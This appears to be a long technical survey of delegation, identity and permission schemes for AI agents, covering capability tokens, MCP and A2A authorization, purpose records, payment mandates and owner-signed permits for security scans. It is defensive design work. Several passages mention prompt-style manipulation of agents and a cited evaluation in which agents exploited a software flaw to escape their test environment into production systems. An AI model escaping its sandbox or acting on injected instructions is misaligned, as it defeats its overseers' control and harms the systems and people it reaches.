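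*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) describes a delegation system for agents built on macaroons and compares it with OAuth token exchange. Adding a restriction was about 30 times faster than exchanging a token, and the system used up to three times less bandwidth. Most of the gain comes from the planner not having to contact a central server for each handover. Services at the end of the chain still use the central server to verify the macaroons they receive.

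A macaroon can only narrow the permissions its first holder received, so Veski and colleagues also try to make the initial grant small. When a user types a request such as "Salary of Project Phoenix lead?", a small language model compares it with descriptions of every available permission and selects the closest matches, such as reading project data and reading personnel data. The selection was exactly right about 90% of the time, even in a system with more than 3,100 functions. Otherwise, the agent could lack a permission it needs or hold an unnecessary one. The design also assumes that the agents' code is trustworthy and that the danger comes from their language models and hostile users, so it offers less protection against an operator who wrote the planner.

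### Biscuit

To verify a macaroon you need the key K, and anyone with K can also create new macaroons. Prakash (2026) objects in *AIP* that this makes every verifier a potential forger. For the scanning company to verify macaroons issued by Alice's firm, the firm would have to share K, and the company could then grant itself any permission. The firm could instead verify each macaroon itself, but then every scan would require a call to the firm.

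Biscuit, a newer format, replaces the shared key with pairs of private and public keys. The issuer writes Alice's limits into a first block and adds a new public key. It signs both with its own private key, and sends the private key that matches the new public key along with the token. To narrow the token, the planner does the following:

1. It writes a second block with the tighter limits.
2. It creates another pair of keys and adds the public one to the block.
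3. It signs the block with the private key that came with the token.
4. It replaces that private key with the one it has just created, and passes the token on.

The scanning company needs only the issuer's public key to check the token. That key verifies the first block, which contains the public key for the second, and so on to the end. The subagent can't remove the planner's block, because a token that ended at the first block would need the private key that the planner removed from the token. The scanning company can't use the public keys to create its own tokens.

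Biscuit expresses its limits as rules in Datalog, a logic language, so a block can combine conditions on the tool, the time and the type of agent. Veski and colleagues preferred macaroons because public-key signatures take longer to compute and Biscuit tokens are larger. Prakash's measurements suggest that the difference rarely matters for agents, since his programs checked a Biscuit token with five handovers in less than a millisecond.

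Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, suggest building Delegation Capability Tokens for agents on either format. In their example, an agent has a token for a server connected to Google Drive and restricts it to reading files in one folder before passing it on. The next agent could restrict it further, which they consider especially useful in long chains. Prakash points out that this Google DeepMind work is a position paper with no protocol or program. Its tokens illustrate what such a protocol could include.

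### Limits without names, names without limits

A plain macaroon can prove that its holder may send 100 requests to `web-1` before 10:30, but not who the holder is. It doesn't name the planner unless someone adds the name as a restriction, and the subagent could pass a copy to any other program. Biscuit has the same limitation because its throwaway keys show that some holder added a block, but not which one. If the 100 requests did damage, the scanning company could trace the token's identifier to the issuer and learn who the token was created for, but not how it got from there to the subagent.

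The nested `act` claim has the opposite weakness. It can name every agent in the chain without narrowing what the last one may do.

Names and limits together still don't show that the agent did only what the token covered. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) distinguishes evidence of who an agent is, evidence that a particular request satisfies a policy, and evidence of what the agent then did. For example, a perfect chain for a scan of `web-1` doesn't show what traffic the scanning tool sent.

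### The Agent Identity Protocol

Prakash's Agent Identity Protocol (AIP), published in March 2026, is designed to combine names, limits and results in one token. It uses an ordinary signed web token for a single hop and a Biscuit token with three kinds of block for longer chains.

Alice's side signs an authority block, which sets the initial permissions, a spending limit, an expiry time and the maximum number of handovers (three by default). The planner then adds a delegation block, which names the planner and the subagent, narrows the permissions, and must include some text on why the planner is delegating. Unlike in plain Biscuit, the planner signs with its own long-term key, so the block also identifies the planner. When the work ends, the subagent can add a completion block with the outcome, the cost and a digest of the result.

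A short-lived subagent doesn't need an account. The planner creates a key pair for it, and the public key serves as the subagent's name. That name means nothing outside the chain, so a reader has to follow the signatures back to the authority block to learn who is responsible.

Prakash compared eleven categories of earlier work against seven properties that he thinks agent identity requires:

1. Anyone can verify a token with public keys, without a shared secret.
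2. A holder can narrow a token without contacting the issuer.
3. The limits can express more than a flat list of permissions.
4. The same identity works across different agent protocols.
5. The token ties the result of a task to its authorization.
6. The system needs no blockchain or other heavy infrastructure.
7. The system supports agents that exist only briefly.

AIP has all seven of these properties, and none of the earlier approaches has more than four. The comparison is a useful checklist, but Prakash both chose the properties and designed AIP. He overstates OAuth's weakness when he writes that token exchange leaves no record of the original chain. The nested `act` claim can hold one, although the standard doesn't require it.

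He tested the protocol with programs in Python and Rust on one laptop. Each delegation block added 340 to 380 bytes, less than a record in `delegation_chain`. Over a local web connection, AIP added about 0.2 milliseconds to a tool call. He also did ten runs in which one agent delegated to another, both using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Creating, narrowing and checking the tokens took 2.35 milliseconds out of about 2.75 seconds, or 0.086%, and the language model took nearly all the rest. A call to an authorization server would also be a small part of 2.75 seconds, which weakens the case for choosing capability tokens for their speed. They have a stronger advantage when thousands of agents would overload that server, or when two companies have no server in common.

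Prakash then made 100 attempts at each of six attacks, and AIP rejected all 600. The attacks involved using a tool outside the permitted scope, exceeding the maximum number of handovers, reusing an expired token, presenting a token signed with the wrong key, leaving the reason for a delegation empty, and altering a token. Ordinary signed tokens stopped four of these but missed the excessive handovers and the empty reason, which break rules that AIP introduces. The tests therefore show that the programs enforce the protocol's rules, but provide little evidence about an attacker who obeys them. For example, the planner could fill in a false reason, and the check would pass because the field isn't empty.

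Prakash acknowledges that the token cannot prevent an agent from using permitted tools for harmful ends, or several agents from colluding within their permissions. The completion block is also the executing agent's own account of its work unless the delegator or an outside party signs it too.

### Two subagents and 1,000 requests

Attenuation also doesn't limit the total authority passed to several subagents, and this gap matters more than the others when a task is split. Suppose the planner passes its full allowance of 500 requests to `subagent-7` and the same allowance to `subagent-8`. Both tokens are valid because neither subagent has more than the planner had, but together the subagents can send 1,000 requests. Ten subagents could send 5,000.

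If B is the planner's limit and bᵢ is the limit of subagent i, attenuation guarantees that bᵢ ≤ B for each subagent. But Alice wants b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ B, which no token can guarantee alone, because a token is fixed text that doesn't change when another subagent's token is used.

For the same reason, a limit of 500 doesn't restrain even a single subagent unless someone adds up what it spends. AIP sets a spending ceiling for each token but doesn't keep a running balance. The verifier checks that the stated budget isn't negative, and Prakash leaves that tally to the software that runs the agents.

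The planner could avoid the problem by giving each subagent 250 requests. This is safe but wasteful if one subagent needs 400 and the other needs 20. It also depends on the planner, and an intruder who controls the planner has no reason to divide the allowance fairly. The scanning company can't tell whether the planner divided it that way. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge that a valid token in their design proves one path but doesn't rule out parallel ones.

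Alice needs a shared count, tied to an identifier that all the subagents' tokens carry. Every tool would report to this count before acting. *Bounded Agents*, the delegation security paper from the first section, proposes such a system, which keeps a history of the session and its budgets. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, note that its guarantee assumes the system decides on one request at a time. Suppose the count is 499 and both subagents ask at once. If the system handles their requests in parallel, each may find one request left, and the total reaches 501. To prevent this, all requests have to queue in one place, which brings back the central server that capability tokens were supposed to make unnecessary.

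If the connection fails and the scanning tool doesn't answer, the subagent can't know whether the scan took place. In Zhou and Zhang's example of a purchase whose outcome is unknown, returning the reserved money to the budget could allow an extra purchase, but holding it indefinitely could block useful work. They list coordinating shared limits in such cases as an open problem.

Requests also have to be counted across companies. If `subagent-7` uses one scanning company and `subagent-8` uses another, each company can enforce the limit of 500 requests without knowing the combined total. Even an accurate total wouldn't reveal a harmful combination of permitted tasks. Detecting that requires a record of what each subagent did.

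### Withdrawing one link

At 10:10 the firm discovers that someone has tampered with the planner's instructions, and it withdraws the planner's delegation to the subagent. Under the rules of `delegation_chain`, every token derived from that hop becomes invalid, including any that the subagent has passed on. To detect the withdrawal, the scanning tool can query the authorization server about each token in the chain before every scan, or subscribe to withdrawal notices. Otherwise it depends on tokens expiring soon, and Liu and colleagues recommend a lifetime of 5 to 15 minutes. Prakash also relies mainly on expiry, with tokens that last less than an hour. The subagent's macaroon would remain valid until 10:30 unless its verifier kept a list of cancelled identifiers.

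Withdrawing permission becomes harder when agents share helpers. Suppose Alice's colleague Ben starts a maintenance agent that also delegates scans to the same subagent, which sends its results to a reporting agent. The chain is now a graph, a case that Liu and colleagues leave for later. If the firm shuts down everything below the planner, Ben's job fails although nobody withdrew his permission. If the firm cancels only the tokens on its own servers, it may miss an agent at another company that got its authority through the planner.

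A different team, Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, worked out which agents should lose authority. They call the graph of delegations G and the withdrawn delegation e. The agents that have to stop are:

T(e, G) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e})

reach(G) is the set of agents connected to a trusted root by an unbroken path of delegations, and the backslash means "without". An agent loses its authority only if every path to it went through the withdrawn delegation. The subagent still has a path through Ben's maintenance agent, so T is empty and both the subagent and the reporting agent keep working. Without that path, T would contain both.

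When several delegations are withdrawn at once, a program must calculate their effect together. If the firm withdraws both the planner's and the maintenance agent's delegations, the subagent has no path left and must stop. A program that checked each withdrawal separately against the original graph would find another path each time and leave the subagent running.

A test of the rule on LangGraph, a common framework for building agent systems, ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each. In 320 cases, cancelling the whole branch would have stopped a shared agent that still had a valid path, and VERA preserved the agent in all of them. The test shows that the rule works with real agent software, but it didn't measure how often firms share agents in this way.

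The rule works better for a withdrawn permission than for a break-in. If an intruder controls the subagent, Ben's delegation keeps it running, so the firm has to revoke the subagent's own credentials. The firm must also apply the rule to each permission separately, or Ben's permission for a routine check could keep Alice's broader one in force. VERA also doesn't send notice of withdrawals, so a scanning tool that hasn't yet received one will apply the rule correctly to an out-of-date graph and accept the scan.

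## What do agent protocols pass along within and between organisations?

A signed delegation chain reaches the scanning company only if the agents' messages can carry it. Many of these messages follow one of two open protocols. Agents use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, to call tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, to hand each other tasks. The Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, now oversees both.

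### One tool call in MCP

Suppose the scanning company offers its scanner through an MCP server, the protocol's term for a program that provides tools. Under the current version of MCP, dated 28 July 2026, the subagent's call could look like this, with invented names:

```http
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: scanner.example
Authorization: Bearer eyJhbGciOi...
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28
Mcp-Method: tools/call
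Mcp-Name: list_services

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 1,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "list_services",
    "arguments": { "host": "web-1.firm.example" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {},
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "subagent-7", "version": "1.0"
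      },
      "traceparent": "00-7c1e0b5a94d24f3e8a6b2d10c9f4e713-5d2a8c41e07b96f3-01"
    }
  }
}
```

The `Authorization` line contains the token, shortened here. The `clientInfo` entry contains identifying details that the caller's own software fills in and MCP doesn't verify. The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) tells developers to use this entry for display and logging, not for security decisions.

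If the subagent calls without a token, the server rejects the request and identifies the authorization server to ask for one. A user then approves access in a browser through the usual OAuth process. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) requires the server to reject tokens meant for any other service. A firm could list the agents in the token's nested `act` claims, but these rules don't require it.

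Permissions can accumulate during a job, whereas under attenuation they would shrink as agents divide the work. If a token doesn't cover a request, the server can reply with the scope required, and the client should then ask for a new token that covers both the old scopes and the new ones. The authorization server has to approve the new token, so the subagent can't widen its own access.

The `traceparent` entry contains a number that engineers use to follow one job through several programs. If the planner gave all ten subtasks the same number, two scanning companies could discover that their scans were part of the same job. But the entry is optional, MCP doesn't tie it to the token, and the planner could again use ten unrelated numbers.

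According to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the July version also removed sessions, which had let a server recognise several calls as parts of one exchange. This makes large services easier to run, because any copy of the server can answer any request. But a company looking for a suspicious pattern now has to group calls by token or by an identifier the caller supplies.

An MCP server can also run as a local program on the agent's machine. The standard then advises against the OAuth procedure, and the program takes its credentials from its environment, the settings available to it on that machine. Calls to the program then don't need a token that could name Alice.

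### How MCP servers identify callers in practice

Authorization is optional in MCP, and measurements of how many servers use it are scarce. Prakash cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 MCP servers by the security company Knostic, which found that none authenticated callers. The scan predates the protocol's current version, and the protocol has grown very quickly. In its July release announcement, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported close to half a billion downloads a month for its main development kits.

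More recent evidence comes from the protocol's maintainers, who don't give a count. In the November roadmap of the Model Context Protocol (2026), they write that existing servers "lean on pasted API keys and long-lived refresh tokens". (A program uses a refresh token to get new access tokens without asking the user again.)

In their August post on the Model Context Protocol roadmap, the maintainers also acknowledge a problem with the OAuth procedure itself, which is built around a person approving access in a browser. When a subagent starts overnight, nobody is there to approve its access, so it is tempting to give it a permanent key.

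They plan to add proof of possession and a standard way to use token exchange, so that a subagent could get narrower authority than its parent. The working group for agent identity was still forming in November, and the next version of MCP is due on 30 March 2027. Until then, each firm has to work out its own way to send a delegation chain through MCP.

### One task in A2A

The planner could instead give the scan to an agent that the scanning company runs. Under A2A it would first read that agent's card, a public description of what the agent does and how to reach it. It would then send a message such as:

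```json
{
  "messageId": "msg-0412",
  "role": "ROLE_USER",
  "parts": [
    { "text": "List the services on web-1.firm.example." }
  ]
}
```

The remote agent can answer directly or create a task, which has its own number and a status. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* uses the "user" role for the client's side of the conversation, and the client can be a person's application or another agent. Here `ROLE_USER` means the planner, although someone reading the log might think it means Alice.

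A2A reached version 1.0.0 in March 2026 and 1.0.1 in May. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) examines what these versions standardise and what they leave to developers. AGNTCY builds identity services for agents, so it stands to benefit from finding gaps. One gap is that an A2A message has no field for the operation the caller wants, so the receiving agent has to infer it from the text. In MCP, the tool's name appears in the `Mcp-Name` line, so a firm's gateway can block a particular tool without reading the rest of the request.

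The caller's identity comes from the login that accompanies the message. The agent card lists the login methods the remote agent accepts. According to Waxell, a vendor, these can include OAuth, OpenID Connect, API keys and mutual TLS (in which both sides present certificates). A2A therefore works with either a token that names Alice and both agents or a key that her whole firm shares.

| Question | MCP tool call | A2A message |
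| :- | :- | :- |
| Who is calling? | The token or key; `clientInfo`, which nobody verifies | The login that accompanies the message |
| For whom? | The token, if its issuer included a name | The token, if there is one and its issuer included a name |
| With what authority? | The token's scope | The token's scope, or whatever the remote agent allows that login |
| For what purpose? | No standard field | Free text, if the caller mentions it |
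| As part of which job? | `traceparent`, optional | `contextId`, optional, which groups related tasks |

A2A does let an agent pause a task and mark it as needing authorization. The remote agent could do this if it decided that it needed to log in to `web-1`. An agent that is working on a task for another agent can then pause its own task too, so the request travels up the chain until it reaches a person, in this case Alice. She would see what the remote agent wants to do and could compare it with what she originally asked for. AGNTCY argues that she needs both pieces of information to judge the request.

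The protocol doesn't define what Alice's approval covers, how long it lasts or how she could withdraw it, and agents must not assume that it applies to later messages in the same task. AGNTCY proposes a signed authorization tied to the task's number, with a list of permitted actions and a short lifetime, but its own service doesn't issue them yet.

AGNTCY also sketches an extension in which the planner would declare the operation it is requesting, such as listing services. If the message then included a request for a login test, the remote agent would refuse or pause. The declaration could only narrow what the planner was already allowed to do, because otherwise a caller could gain permissions by claiming them. Nobody has registered this extension, and even with it the remote agent would be told what the planner is requesting but not why.

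### What a signed agent card proves

An agent card lists the agent's skills, its web address and the login methods it accepts, and can state which scopes each skill requires. A client reads the card before it has any reason to trust the agent. Someone who replaced the card could send the client's calls to another address or remove a login requirement, according to *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for AG2, a toolkit for building agents.

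A signature protects against this. The same card can be written with its entries in a different order or with different spacing, so the signer converts it to a standard form before signing. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the client does the same conversion and checks the signature with a public key. The signature includes the key's name and an address where the client can fetch the key.

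An impostor can sign a card and point that address to their own key, and the check would then succeed. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a vendor's guide, therefore recommends that the client also have rules for which signers to accept and what to do when one of them withdraws a key. Signing is optional in A2A, and in AG2's toolkit a developer has to switch on signing and checking separately.

With good rules, Alice's planner can use the card's signature to establish that the scanning company published the card and that nobody has changed it. As with any signed document, the description could still be inaccurate.

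The card also describes the agent that receives a task, not where the task came from, and every client gets the same public card. Even if the planner published its own card, that card would be the same whether Alice, Ben or an intruder started the job. AGNTCY's "Agent Badge", a signed credential that can contain the card, adds evidence about which organisation published the agent, but it doesn't identify the principal behind a task either.

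### Between companies that know each other

The token examples so far work only if the scanning company can check tokens from Alice's firm. To check them, it needs a trust anchor, a key it accepts as a starting point without further proof. In Lampson's example, the second company's trust anchor was the employer's key.

OAuth identity chaining lets each company keep its own authorization server. In Alice's case it works like this:

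1. The subagent asks the firm's authorization server to exchange its token for a signed grant, addressed to the scanning company's authorization server.
2. The subagent presents the grant to that second server.
3. The second server checks the grant against the firm's public key and its own policy, and issues a new access token.
4. The scanning tool accepts the new token because its own company's server signed it.

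The scanning tool doesn't need to handle the firm's keys. But the second server writes the final token, and it could replace Alice's name with a customer number or leave out the planner. The first server can also shorten the record before it reaches the tool.

MCP's Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension builds on the same idea. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, it lets organisations set up access centrally, so that employees find their tools connected when they first log in. This saves Alice from approving each tool and gives the firm one place to remove access. But it also means that her name in the token no longer shows that she approved that particular connection.

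The agents also need an identity at the other company. Usually someone registers each agent with each partner and exchanges a secret, so a firm with 20 agents and ten partners could need 200 registrations. MCP now recommends Client ID Metadata Documents, which let the agent's software use a web address as its name. The partner's authorization server reads the software's details and public keys at that address. This shows that whoever runs the software controls a web domain, but the partner still needs the token to learn about Alice.

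### Between strangers

Identity chaining works only if the scanning company's server already trusts the firm's server. In *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity*, Reece (2026) asks what conditions would let agents work across companies without that existing trust. The August draft, addressed to the IETF's WIMSE working group, sets out ten requirements but proposes no protocol. Reece argues that no widely deployed mechanism meets all ten.

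Several of the requirements concern the chain itself. The scanning company should be able to verify that no hop widened its authority and that no agent replaced Alice's name with another. It should also check the agent's permissions and Alice's separately. Suppose the company's reporting agent may open any customer's scan reports, but Alice may see only her own firm's. If the company checks only the agent's permissions, someone could trick the agent into opening another customer's report for Alice. If the agent inherits everything Alice can do, an intruder who takes it over gets all of her access.

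Reece also wants the scanning company to decide without contacting Alice's firm during the call. A callback takes time, fails when the firm's server is down, and lets the firm see every time its agent uses the service. But without callbacks, the company learns late that a permission has been withdrawn, so Reece would set a maximum age for the list of withdrawals. If the firm withdraws a permission at 10:10 and the scanning company accepts lists up to five minutes old, the permission should stop working by about 10:15. If no new list arrives, the company should refuse the call.

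For sensitive actions, a person's approval should apply to one exact action and work only once, and no agent in the chain should be able to remove the approval requirement. This is much stricter than A2A's pause, where developers decide what an approval means.

First contact is the hardest part, because the scanning company has to find out whether a public key belongs to the real firm or to someone who registered a similar name. Software can automatically download the key of a firm the company has never heard of, but the company still has to make this check. Reece concludes that no technology removes it, although the companies need to do it only once, because the firm can sign each new key with the old one.

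How much this matters depends on the service. An agent that looks up train times can reasonably accept callers from unknown companies. A company that scans other people's servers has good reason to require a contract and a phone call first, much as NIST's guide calls for a signed plan before a penetration test. Reece likewise allows the level of proof to vary with the consequences of the action.

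### Where the record stops

The chain can also end inside a company that follows the rules. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids an MCP server to forward the token it received. To call another service, the server must use a separate token issued for that service, but the rule doesn't require the new token to identify Alice.

Suppose the scanning company rents machines from a hosting company and uses one API key for all its customers' requests. The token that the scanning company received contained Alice's name, both agents and a narrow scope, but the hosting company receives only the key. If someone complains about the traffic, the hosting company can identify the scanning company but nobody earlier in the chain. The investigation can continue only if the scanning company logged which incoming token led to which outgoing call.

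Better technology later in the chain doesn't repair the gap. The hosting company might use signed records for all its own agents, and each signature would be valid, but the chain would begin with the scanning company and nothing in it would show that an earlier part was missing. An ordinary billing arrangement causes the gap here, but an intruder could also cut a chain on purpose.

An agent that runs inside Alice's account on her laptop may also bypass the chain by using her saved passwords and open sessions. Reece points out that a system could meet all ten requirements and still not control what an agent does with such access. The remedy is to run agents where they have no other credentials and to have services refuse a user's login when an agent presents it. The second measure requires a service to tell the agent from the user, and Fisher and Galluzzo found that online shops often can't.

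AGNTCY cites an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation to argue for task-bound permissions. In that evaluation, agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape their test environment and reached the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AGNTCY blames authority that was tied to the agents rather than to their task. The example only partly supports this, because an agent that gets in through a software flaw doesn't need permission. Narrower tokens could have stopped the agents only at systems that still checked them.

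## Can a declared purpose be checked?

MCP has no standard field for the purpose of a task, and A2A has only the message text. Designers could easily add a field, but people use the word "purpose" for three different things, and software can enforce only one of them.

Alice's stated reason might be that she wants to find weaknesses in her firm's web server before criminals do. She also sets limits, such as 100 requests to `web-1` before 10:30. Her real aim might be to repair the server or to sell a list of its weaknesses.

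| Kind of purpose | In Alice's test | What software can do with it |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Stated reason | "Find weaknesses so that we can fix them" | Record it, show it to a person, prove later that nobody changed it |
| Limits | `web-1`, 100 requests, until 10:30 | Compare each request with them and refuse the ones that don't fit |
| Real aim | Repair the server, or sell the findings | Estimate it from what the agents do |

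An intruder can give the same reason as Alice, as the operators in Anthropic's 2025 case did when they claimed to be security testers.

### Limits that a service can enforce

An ordinary OAuth scope such as `scan:web-server` has little room for detail. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell (2023), in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, standardised a parameter called `authorization_details`, which holds structured data instead. For Alice's test it could look like this, with an invented type:

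```json
{
  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "security_scan",
      "actions": ["list_services"],
      "hosts": ["web-1.firm.example"],
      "not_after": "2026-12-07T10:30:00Z",
      "max_requests": 100
    }
  ]
}
```

The authorization server puts the details it has granted into the token, and the service enforces them. Protocol Explorer's *OAuth 2.0 — Rich Authorization Requests (RAR)* gives the example of a €250 bank payment. A scope called `payments` could cover any payment, whereas the detailed authorization covers one payment of that sum to one recipient. The scanning tool could likewise refuse a scan of `web-2`, or any scan at 10:31.

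Both sides have to know what `security_scan` and `max_requests` mean. Zehavi (2026), in *OAuth 2.0 RAR Metadata and Error Signaling*, notes that the standard has no common way to describe such types, so companies rely on private agreements. Zehavi's June draft would let software look up the descriptions automatically. Hardt (2026), in *AAuth Protocol*, doubts that shared vocabularies can work on a large scale, because they are manageable within one service but "combinatorially explosive across arbitrary services". UMA, an earlier attempt at machine-readable permissions between organisations, stalled because the parties couldn't agree on what the permissions meant.

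This objection is weaker for security testing than for general assistants. Test plans already use a small vocabulary of addresses, dates, excluded systems and forbidden techniques, so a shared type for scans looks achievable.

### A reason for the person who approves

The two proposals named AAuth treat purpose very differently. *AAuth* (Rosenberg and White, 2025) is designed for customer-support agents that people reach by phone or text message, so the agent can't send them to a login page. When an action needs a staff member's approval, such as a transfer of funds, the agent sends the authorization server the scopes it wants and a `reason`, a short explanation in ordinary language.

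The server has to show the agent's reason, word for word, to the person who decides. It also shows a description of each scope, which it fetches from the service the agent wants to use. The agent can't edit those descriptions, so if it wrote "check the balance" while requesting permission to move money, the person could see the mismatch.

No software checks the reason the agent gives. The agent's language model may have misunderstood the caller, or an attacker may have told it what to write. After approval, the agent receives an ordinary OAuth token, and Rosenberg and White's draft, which expired in April 2026, has no rule for passing the reason on to the service.

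### A mission and its digest

Hardt's AAuth has a fuller record, called a mission. *Mission Architecture on AAuth*, a practitioner's comparison of two such designs, gives the motive: *Mission Architecture on AAuth* argues that agents need a record of authority that outlasts single tokens, slow approvals and handovers. In Alice's test, a mission would work as follows:

1. The planner proposes a text such as "Test our three web servers for weaknesses this morning. Change no data." It can add the tools and services it expects to use.
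2. Alice's person server, a server she has chosen to represent her, shows her the proposal. She can question the planner or change the text.
3. When she approves, the person server stores the exact text and computes its digest.
4. The tokens for the job carry the digest.

Nobody can later attach the tokens to a different text, because the digest wouldn't match. The scanning company can't read the mission from the digest, as Hardt intends. A service should enforce its own precise rules, while the person server judges each new request against the mission. Only the person server has the text, the history of the agent's requests and a way to reach Alice. Hardt gives the example of asking it whether a $10,000 flight is reasonable for a weekend trip. Alice could answer such questions herself, or an AI system could answer for her.

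The mission itself enforces little. Its list of approved tools is only a record, because the agent uses tools on its own machine, where no other party can watch. Its list of services doesn't limit the agent either. Hardt calls the access token the only hard control in AAuth, and that token covers only remote services.

A mission adds a text that someone can compare with the agent's conduct. Researchers have tried to automate parts of this comparison. According to Zhou and Zhang, a system called Conseca derives limits from trusted parts of an agent's context, and another called Task Shield checks whether an action contributes to the user's task. Zhou and Zhang stress that an action isn't permitted just because it is relevant to a task, so a declared purpose should never widen what the token allows.

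A user's actions also reveal a false purpose only once they differ from what an honest user would do. In a test of a web server, a request for the payroll database's password would look odd, but a request to list the server's services would not.

Two of Hardt's choices limit what the scanning company could learn. Earlier versions of the protocol recorded the delegation chain in an `act` claim. Hardt removed it, arguing that a service has no relationship with the distant parties and can't evaluate them. The person server keeps the chain instead. Each person also chooses their own person server. In one of AAuth's modes, any such server can vouch for a person without prior arrangement with the service, so an intruder could run one and approve his own mission.

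### One mandate, from approval to purchase

Payments are an example of what limits can achieve when everyone checks them. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol, AP2, in September 2025 and has since given it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes login standards. AP2 uses signed documents called mandates to record what a user has authorized. A checkout mandate covers the goods, and a payment mandate covers the money. Each can be open, setting conditions for a future purchase, or closed, authorizing one particular purchase.

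AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* includes sample mandates for a user who wants an agent to buy a pair of limited-edition gold sneakers without further help.

1. The shopping agent drafts two open mandates. The checkout mandate allows one pair of these sneakers from one named shop. The payment mandate allows up to $200 to the same shop, and contains a digest that ties it to the checkout mandate.
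2. A "trusted surface", an approval screen that runs without a language model, shows the conditions to the user. The user confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the screen's software signs both mandates. They contain the agent's public key, so that another program can't use them, and in the sample they last an hour. The user can now leave.
3. The agent fills a cart. The shop signs the resulting order, which is for one pair at $199.
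4. The agent writes two closed mandates, each with a digest of the shop's signed order, and signs them with its own key.
5. The credential provider, which supplies the means of payment, compares the payment with the open mandate. The sum is under $200 and the shop is the right one, so it issues a payment token.
6. The shop checks that the order is the one it signed and that the goods meet the user's conditions. It then starts the payment.
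7. The payment processor confirms that the payment belongs to this order. The processor and the shop return signed receipts.

If the shop can't tell whether the order meets the conditions, it can require the user to come back and approve the exact purchase. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires all of these checks to run in ordinary, predictable code, even at a company that otherwise uses AI agents. In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together show what the user approved and what each company received.

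The system has weak points. The agent's provider signs the sample mandates in place of the user, which AP2 allows if the other companies trust that provider. The shop then depends on the provider's word that the user agreed. AP2 also forbids the agent to present an open mandate again unless the first attempt was rejected, since it could otherwise buy two pairs. But it is the agent that must follow this rule, and AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker, so a cautious credential provider would keep its own count. The current version does not cover passing a mandate from one shopping agent to another.

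According to FARIGATE, a vendor of software that checks mandates, publicity for the first version described an "intent" mandate. The current open mandates contain limits. Nobody in the chain knows why the user wants gold sneakers, and the sale doesn't depend on the reason.

### Who could play the shop's part in a security test?

The comparison works because the shop is selling its own goods and knows exactly what they are. It sets the price, signs the order and can check both against the mandate, which uses the same item numbers and currency.

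The scanning company can partly check a declared purpose by comparing each scan with Alice's limits on hosts, time and number of requests. But the scans send traffic to a server the company doesn't own, and Alice's mandate doesn't show that she has the right to permit this. If she listed a competitor's server as the host, every signature would still be valid and every request would fit the limits.

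The missing party is the owner of the server. If the owner also signs, Alice's claim that she may test the server becomes checkable. Her firm could issue a permit like this one, in an invented format:

```json
{
  "owner": "firm.example",
  "hosts": ["web-1.firm.example", "web-2.firm.example",
            "web-3.firm.example"],
  "activities": ["list_services", "test_known_flaws"],
  "not_before": "2026-12-07T10:00:00Z",
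  "not_after": "2026-12-07T12:00:00Z",
  "tester_key": "...",
  "contact": "security@firm.example",
  "owner_signature": "..."
}
```

The scanning company would fetch the firm's public key from `firm.example` and check the signature. It would then confirm that the planner holds the tester's key, that the subagent's authority comes from the planner, and that the requested scan falls within the permit. An impostor could copy Alice's stated reason word for word but couldn't produce the owner's signature.

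The permit would also make Alice's real aim less important, because it proves the owner's agreement, which separates a test from an intrusion. It can't prove what she will do with the results, but the owner accepted that risk by choosing her. Programmes that vet security professionals don't verify this agreement, because they check the tester and not the target.

A simpler method is for Alice to prove that she controls the domain. The scanning company gives her a random string, and she publishes it either in a file on the server or in the domain's entry in DNS, the internet's directory of names and addresses. Companies that issue website security certificates use this kind of check, as do some commercial scanning services.

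Whoever controls a domain can point its name at any address, including that of somebody else's server, so a string in the directory doesn't show that the machine at that address belongs to the same person. A file on the machine is better evidence, although a hosting company may own the machine and have its own rules about scans. Neither method shows that the employee who published the string or file had the firm's permission.

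None of the agent protocols described so far has a standard credential for an owner's consent to a security test. Today that consent is mainly paperwork, such as the signed plan and short memorandum in NIST's guide, which contain much the same information as the permit above.

Hardt's AAuth comes closest to checking a declared purpose. In most OAuth systems a service only checks tokens, but in AAuth it can also sign a statement of what the agent has requested. The statement includes the service's identity, the requested scope, the mission's digest and a fingerprint of the agent's key. An attacker can't substitute another service without invalidating the signature. But this only works if the service takes part in the exchange, and a scan often tests how a server responds to strangers who don't follow this procedure. The scanning company would have to get the server owner's signature before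 it sent any traffic.

UCP, a shopping protocol that works with AP2, combines signatures by having the buyer's side sign the complete order, including the shop's signature. The subagent could similarly sign each scan request together with the owner's permit, so that nobody could later separate the two.

### What a permit would cost

Alice would have to wait for someone with the firm's signing key. This adds little delay to a test planned weeks ahead, because the parties already sign a plan. The wait matters more on the evening when news of a serious flaw breaks and every firm wants to know whether it is affected. A permit that lasts a year would avoid the wait, but anyone who took over the planner could use the permit until it expired.

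A permit also discloses part of the test plan. If it listed the excluded systems, the scanning company would learn that the payroll database exists and that the firm worries about it. AP2 lets an agent reveal only the conditions that a particular company needs to check. A permit could work the same way, so that a company scanning `web-1` would see only that host. Some firms test whether their own security staff notice an attack, and they would need a permit that the scanning company could verify without alerting those staff.

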